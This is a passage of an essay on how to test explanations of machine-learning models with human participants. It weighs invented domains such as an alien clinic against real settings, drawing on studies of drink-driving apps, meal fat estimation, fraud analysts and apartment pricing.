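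A forbidden input is harder to detect when a model uses a substitute for it. A lender's model that isn't given race may still use postcodes that are closely related to it, and people need to know the neighbourhoods to notice. In an invented domain where glow is the forbidden input, an experimenter could make glow depend on diet, tell participants about the link, and have the model use diet. The test would then measure whether people can connect two facts as well as whether they can find a word in an explanation.

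Another option is for the explanation to report how often the model is right when it relies on a particular input, as Chen and colleagues suggest. If participants learned that a model is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when it relies on lung strength, they would know to be careful with those predictions without knowing anything about lungs. But someone has to measure these rates by comparing the model's answers with the right ones. In the pneumonia records, this would not have revealed the problem, because few asthmatics died and the predictions of low risk looked accurate.

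### What taught knowledge lacks

The manual makes the task easier than a doctor's because the experimenter has chosen the relevant facts. If it lists five facts and one contradicts the model, participants know where to look, whereas a doctor has to recall the right fact from thousands. If the manual stays on the screen, participants can compare the two texts, so the task is still verification, with more to read. Taking the manual away adds a test of memory, and adding many irrelevant facts makes the search more realistic. But participants can still find only the mistakes that the experimenter thought to plant, and the researchers in the pneumonia project held back the neural networks because of mistakes that nobody had thought of.

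Experience also includes knowledge that rarely appears in a manual. The asthma rule made sense only to people who knew what happens to asthmatics who arrive at a hospital with pneumonia. In 91% of the records the heart rate was zero, because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal, and no recorded rate was between 40 and 120. A graph of risk against heart rate therefore looks strange to anyone who doesn't know how the hospital kept its records. Chen, Liao and colleagues note in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that the intuitions people weigh against an AI may come from knowledge of the subject, previous experience of the task, or pattern recognition. A manual supplies only knowledge of the subject. Participants could acquire some of the rest by treating several hundred aliens before the test, but this would make the experiment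 long and expensive.

People may also hold taught knowledge with a different degree of confidence than knowledge from experience. Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time says that a patient can safely go home. A doctor whose experience makes her 90% sure that the patient is in danger starts at odds of 9 to 1. The model's advice reduces these to 9 to 4, so she should still admit the patient. A participant who is only two-thirds sure of what the manual implies starts at 2 to 1, ends at 2 to 4, and should follow the model. This calculation assumes that the person's mistakes and the model's are unrelated. Both people know the same fact and respond reasonably, but only the doctor overrules the model. Participants could also be more confident than the doctor, since they may treat everything in the manual as certain because the experimenter invented the world. An experimenter could measure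 how sure participants are before they see the advice, or tell them how often the manual is wrong.

Finally, everyone in the experiment reads the same manual, whereas experts disagree. One doctor may think that patients with chest pain have a lower risk because they get to hospital sooner, while another suspects an error in the records. An experimenter could imitate this disagreement by giving participants different manuals and letting them discuss the model, but would still know which manual was right. Caruana and colleagues did not know which explanation of the chest pain result was right, and could only propose further investigation.

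### Following an explanation and catching a mistake

Invented domains are better suited to the model's rule than to Chen and colleagues' other two targets. They can show whether people are able to follow an explanation, and prior knowledge mostly makes that harder to measure.

Experimenters can use an invented domain to test whether participants notice a model's mistakes, if they give participants the standard for judging them. Such a test can show whether one form of explanation makes a known kind of mistake easier to see than another does. Failure is more informative than success, because the participants know what to look for. If they have just learned that weak lungs are dangerous and still don't notice that the model treats weak lungs as a good sign, the explanation probably obscures the mistake, and a designer should improve it before showing it to doctors.

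No score from such a test can predict how many of a particular model's mistakes experts will catch. That depends on which mistakes the model makes, what the experts know, and how often they have a reason to be suspicious. Caruana and colleagues single out three of the 56 terms in their pneumonia model that seemed to lower the risk because of the care patients had received. Participants in an experiment where half of the rules are wrong soon learn to expect errors, but a doctor reading 56 mostly sensible graphs may stop looking closely before reaching a misleading one, such as the one for chest pain.

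## Whether the results carry over to real decisions

The size of an explanation's effect, its ranking against other explanations and the mechanism behind the effect may each carry over to real decisions, and each needs different evidence. Suppose one explanation raises the accuracy of decisions about invented patients from 50% to 80%, and another raises it to 70%. A hospital choosing between them might hope for the same 30-point gain from the first. It might hope only that the first will still be better, or that whatever made it better will also matter to doctors.

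The size of an explanation's effect depends on what users already know, how hard their cases are and how often the machine is wrong. A hospital will differ from an alien clinic in all of these, so the size can only be established by measuring it with the hospital's own staff and cases. The ranking of explanations can stay the same even if every score changes. To check this, researchers have to test at least two explanations in both settings and see whether the same one does better. Results for the alien recipes and medicines largely agreed, but both domains were invented, so the agreement doesn't show that a ranking carries over to real decisions. Wang and Yin found that the benefits of explanations differed between two real subjects, though the models and cases differed too.

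To check whether a mechanism carries over, researchers change the supposed cause in both the invented and the real setting and see whether people respond the same way. A mechanism can carry over even when the ranking of explanations does not. For example, an explanation full of medical terms may rank low in an alien clinic, where people have to look the terms up, and high in a real hospital, where they don't.

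### One set of cases in two subjects

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) presented the same cases in a familiar and an unfamiliar domain. In the familiar one, an app judged whether people were over the legal limit to drive, based on their weight, gender, how much they had drunk, over how long, and whether they had eaten. In the unfamiliar one, a fictional app judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The numbers stayed the same but the inputs got new names. Units of alcohol became pH, for example, and an empty or full stomach became a "PNEC rating" of EC10 or EC50.

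Participants studied 16 cases with the app's decisions and rated how helpful each explanation was. Some read counterfactual explanations (for example, Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more), and others read causal ones (for example, Zoe was under the limit because she drank little). They then judged 16 new cases without seeing the app's decisions. In two experiments (177 and 184 people), they predicted what the app would decide. In the other two (173 and 186 people), they said whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. For each task, one experiment used an app that followed a standard formula for blood alcohol, and the other used an app that reversed every decision and explanation.

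The table shows how often participants' answers matched the app's. The last two columns are estimates, explained below.

| Task | Subject | Correct app | Reversed app | From prior beliefs | Learned from the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the app | Alcohol | 66% | 42% | 62% | 4 points |
| Predict the app | Chemicals | 56% | 52% | 52% | 4 points |
| Decide for oneself | Alcohol | 63% | 43% | 60% | 3 points |
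| Decide for oneself | Chemicals | 57% | 53% | 52% | 5 points |

A researcher who had used only the correct app would conclude that people understand an app better in a familiar subject, and one who had used only the reversed app would conclude the opposite. Suppose that beliefs alone would lead participants to the correct app's answer with probability *p*, and that studying either app raises their agreement with it by *l*. Agreement is then *p* + *l* with the correct app and (1 − *p*) + *l* with the reversed one. Solving for *p* and *l* gives the last two columns. People learned about equally little in the two subjects, and almost all of the difference came from what they already believed about alcohol.

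The calculation assumes that people learn as easily from an app that contradicts their beliefs as from one that confirms them, and it compares different groups of people. Every group also received explanations, so the 3 to 5 points include whatever participants learned from the cases alone. Still, the calculation illustrates why the size of a score carries over so badly, since the same cases with the same kind of explanation produced scores from 42% to 66%.

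The ranking of the two explanations looks more stable. When participants predicted the correct app's output, they rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but the two led to equally accurate predictions. When participants decided for themselves, counterfactual explanations led to more accurate decisions. With the reversed app, neither kind was significantly better on any measure. The difference between the explanations did not depend significantly on the subject in any of the four experiments.

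This is weaker support than it sounds. Celar and Byrne calculated that about 171 people would give them a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. By the usual convention, a medium-sized interaction in this design means that one explanation's advantage over the other differs by a full standard deviation between the two domains. For example, counterfactual explanations might be half a standard deviation better for alcohol and half a standard deviation worse for chemicals. The experiments would probably have detected a reversal that large, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

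The proportion of cases with good outcomes, which is chosen by whoever invents the domain, may matter more than the subject. When participants decided for themselves, they were about 15 points more accurate with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones on cases with a good outcome (under the limit, or safe), but about 8 points less accurate on cases with a bad outcome. Half of the cases had good outcomes, so accuracy was higher overall with counterfactual explanations. By these estimates, it would have been higher with causal explanations if fewer than about 35% of the outcomes had been good.

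The chemical app is fictional, but pH and exposure times are real, and some participants will already have had ideas about them. The experiments therefore compare a familiar subject with an unfamiliar one, which is close to, but not the same as, comparing a real subject with an invented one.

### Predicting a machine and making a decision

Many tests in invented domains simplify the task as well as replacing the subject. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined the effect of simplifying the task while keeping a real subject, food. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers made the AI wrong a quarter of the time.

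In one experiment, 183 people did a simulation task in which they predicted the AI's decision. In another, 102 people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them received both the AI's recommendation and explanations. Everyone who received explanations saw two kinds, one showing four similar meals and the other listing the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| Measure | Predicting the AI | Making the decision |
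|---|---|---|
| Trust with similar meals (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredients (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Kind of explanation that most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy with similar meals when the AI was wrong | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy with ingredients when the AI was wrong | 41% | 48% |

In the simulation task, people preferred the similar meals to the ingredients, and their accuracy did not differ between the two. People making the decision preferred the ingredients, but caught significantly more of the AI's mistakes with the similar meals. Testing only the simulation task would therefore have misled a designer about both preference and accuracy, and people's ratings were misleading even within the realistic task. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

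They suggest that the tasks differ in how much attention people pay to the explanation. People have to study the explanation to predict an AI's decision, but they can judge a plate of food after only glancing at the recommendation. In a smaller study that fits this account, eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which presumably made them attend to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as in the simulation task. However, the tasks also differed in that people predicting the AI saw the true fat content.

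The reversal is a reason to let participants make decisions, and an invented domain allows that, as in the alien clinic, where participants chose the treatment. But inventing the domain might have a similar effect on attention. Someone who knows nothing about alien medicine has to read the rules or trust the machine, whereas someone looking at a plate of chips can use their own judgement. To separate the two effects, researchers could run the simulation task and the decision task in both invented and familiar domains, with the same two explanations throughout. If the ranking changed with the task but not with the domain, they could keep the invented domain and drop the simulation task.

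### Fraud analysts

A real subject, real users and a real decision do not guarantee a realistic result either. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three kinds of feature attribution (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter) on three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed online shop purchases that were hard for the shop's own model to classify. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and kinds of explanation, but made it more like the analysts' job.

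In the earlier experiment, half of the purchases were fraudulent. In the later one, 15% were, as in the shop's real records. The analysts could now also escalate a purchase to a senior colleague instead of accepting or rejecting it. And the researchers measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

revenue lost = (3 × missed fraud + 0.8 × blocked legitimate purchases) / (4 × all legitimate purchases)

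Each term is the total value of those purchases in dollars. The 4 reflects an estimate that a customer is worth the current purchase plus three times that amount in the future. Missing a fraud costs nearly four times as much as blocking a legitimate purchase of the same value. These weights are rough because the researchers chose them after the experiment, partly by asking the analysts.

| Information on the screen | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
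|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Purchase and model's score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Purchase, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 58–67 | 9.7–11.6% |
| Purchase, score and random inputs | – | – | 83% | 56 | 9.0% |

In 2022, the analysts were slower with explanations than with the score alone, and their losses were no lower. A placebo explanation that listed random inputs did about as well as the real ones. The analysts could tell that something was wrong with it, since they rated the quality of their information much lower. Real explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with the score alone, although LIME had the highest losses in the table (the difference was not significant).

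Jesus and colleagues report that explanations in the earlier study did not significantly improve accuracy over the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that study as finding a significant gain from explanations, and they present the later result as a dramatic change. The effect of the score itself reversed more clearly, since it lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by 6 in the second.

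Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is rare. An analyst who accepted every purchase would have been right 85% of the time in 2022, a higher accuracy than any in the table. By the formula, that analyst would have lost about 13% of the revenue, assuming fraudulent and legitimate purchases have the same average value.

The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which ones mattered. But none of the changes required a real domain. An experimenter could make 15% of alien patients ill, let participants refer hard cases to a senior doctor, and count a missed illness as nearly four times as bad as a needless treatment.

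In interviews, the analysts described habits that are harder to imitate in an invented domain, because they depend on past experience that such a domain removes. One analyst paid attention to explanations only if they consistently made sense given that experience. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense, and worked faster as a result. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), who also worked on the 2022 experiment, report in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that explanations did not help people match papers to peer reviewers either.

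### Apartment prices

A larger study in a real subject partly checks the alien results about complexity. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people in four experiments estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied each input by a weight, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first three experiments, one version used these two inputs and another used eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

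In the first two experiments, participants also guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw two weights guessed best, and those who saw eight guessed worst, even worse than those who saw none. This fits the alien results, in which larger sets of rules took longer to use. The agreement is loose, because the researchers showed people weights instead of rules and measured errors in dollars instead of response times. But it suggests that people find larger models harder to follow even when they know something about the subject.

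The second experiment also tested whether unfamiliar prices had affected the results. The researchers divided the prices by ten to bring them close to the national median, and found much the same pattern.

The model greatly overestimated the price of an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. In the first, second and fourth experiments, people who saw the model's weights corrected this overestimate less than people who did not. Seeing only two weights had made it much easier for people to predict the model's output, but it gave no clear advantage in catching this mistake.

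Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, it essentially disappeared for people who saw a red message saying that the apartment was unusual. So a good score on a simulation task is not evidence that people will catch errors.

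Participants pricing alien burrows would first need to learn how many bathrooms a small burrow usually has. An experimenter could then test the proposed mechanism by showing the weights to half the participants and checking whether fewer of them noticed a burrow with too many bathrooms. The same result would suggest that the weights distract people from any unusual case, not just an unusual number of bathrooms.

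### Stakes, participants and time

Mistakes in an invented domain, such as giving an alien the wrong medicine, harm no one. A bonus for good answers raises the stakes a little, but it doesn't give participants a doctor's responsibility for a patient. It is hard to say which way the low stakes bias a test. People might read explanations more carefully when a life depends on it, or they might follow the machine's advice so that they can share the blame. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people avoid effortful thinking even in medical diagnosis, so high stakes do not guarantee careful reading.

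When a decision has stakes, it also depends on people's values, which may have nothing to do with the explanation. When Celar and Byrne asked people whether they would drive, they excluded anyone who strongly believed that nobody should drive after even one drink, along with people who held similarly strong views about chemicals. In the experiment with the correct app, this removed 49 people, about a fifth of the participants. The exclusion makes sense for comparing explanations, since these people might have refused to drive in every case. But they also make decisions in real life, and an explanation that works well in the experiment may not change those decisions.

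Crowd workers and clinicians differ in what they know and in how they read. A clinician who has seen thousands of cases may look at two numbers and ignore the rest of the screen. But experts are scarce. The three fraud analysts were all the partner organisation had. With so few people, Amarasinghe and colleagues had to randomize purchases instead of analysts, and they showed the kinds of explanation in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the differences. Their results describe those three analysts better than they describe other analysts. A test with hundreds of crowd workers gives a precise result, but for people who will never use the system.

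Sessions are also short. The two tasks about food took 7 and 10 minutes on average, and the experiments about alcohol and chemicals took about 15. The fraud analysts pointed out that their managers normally review their decisions and tell them which ones were wrong, so they keep learning. One analyst expected to get faster if he or she came to trust the explanations.

A short test favours explanations that are easy at first sight. Suppose one explanation takes 12 seconds per case from the start, while another takes 20 seconds for each of the first 50 cases and 8 seconds after that. The first is faster in a 20-question experiment, but the second takes less total time over 200 cases, which a busy analyst might review within a week. A test over several days could detect this, and it could still use an invented domain, although participants would gradually stop being novices.

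Explanations of a learned model are also less tidy than the handwritten alien rules. The fraud model had 111 inputs, and each explanation listed only six. Jesus and colleagues found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter explanations of the same purchases shared only 53% of their listed inputs. LIME listed the same input in 90% of its explanations. Learning to read alien rules does not teach a participant what to do when two explanations of one decision disagree, or when an explanation barely changes from case to case.

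### Invented domains as a first stage

Researchers who use invented domains can reply that they never meant their experiments to replace tests on real users. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with real tasks as its rows, kinds of explanation as its columns, and users' performance in the cells. Patterns in the table would show which tasks have similar needs, so that a result for one could guide the choice of explanation for another. Filling in each cell requires an expensive experiment with experts, but simplified tests cost less and can check ideas about what makes tasks similar, such as how much time the user has. Kuhl and colleagues also warn that conclusions from one use, setting and group of people may not apply to others.

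This is a good defence of using invented domains to test mechanisms and find faults. It is a less convincing defence of using them to choose the best of several explanations. A first stage helps with that choice only if it predicts the second stage better than chance, and the experiment on food shows that even the preferred explanation can change with the task.

To find out how well the first stage predicts the second, researchers have to send some of the losing explanations to the second stage too. Suppose they test six explanations in an alien clinic and send only the winner to a hospital, where it helps. The explanation that came last might have helped just as much. If researchers tested both the best and the worst of the six in several hospitals, they could count how often the explanation that did better in the alien clinic also did better in the hospital. Doctors could review old cases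 instead of treating real patients, as the fraud analysts reviewed old purchases.

Language models could take the place of participants in an even cheaper stage before any human test. Their training gives them much broader prior knowledge than any person has. In the experiments by Poché and colleagues described earlier, language models could often predict another model's answers without seeing an explanation. An invented domain should help control for this knowledge, as it does with people, provided the experimenter writes new rules for each test, since a language model may have read published alien questions during training.

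Even then, language models may be poor substitutes for the participants in the alien recipe experiments. Those experiments mainly measured how long people took, and a language model's response time is weak evidence of how hard a person would find the question. If a model makes almost no mistakes with ten short rules, its accuracy can't show which set of rules is easier either. To test whether a model can substitute for people, researchers could give it the same kinds of rules with new words, ask it to rate how hard each set would be for a person to use, and compare its ratings with those that people gave in the alien experiments.
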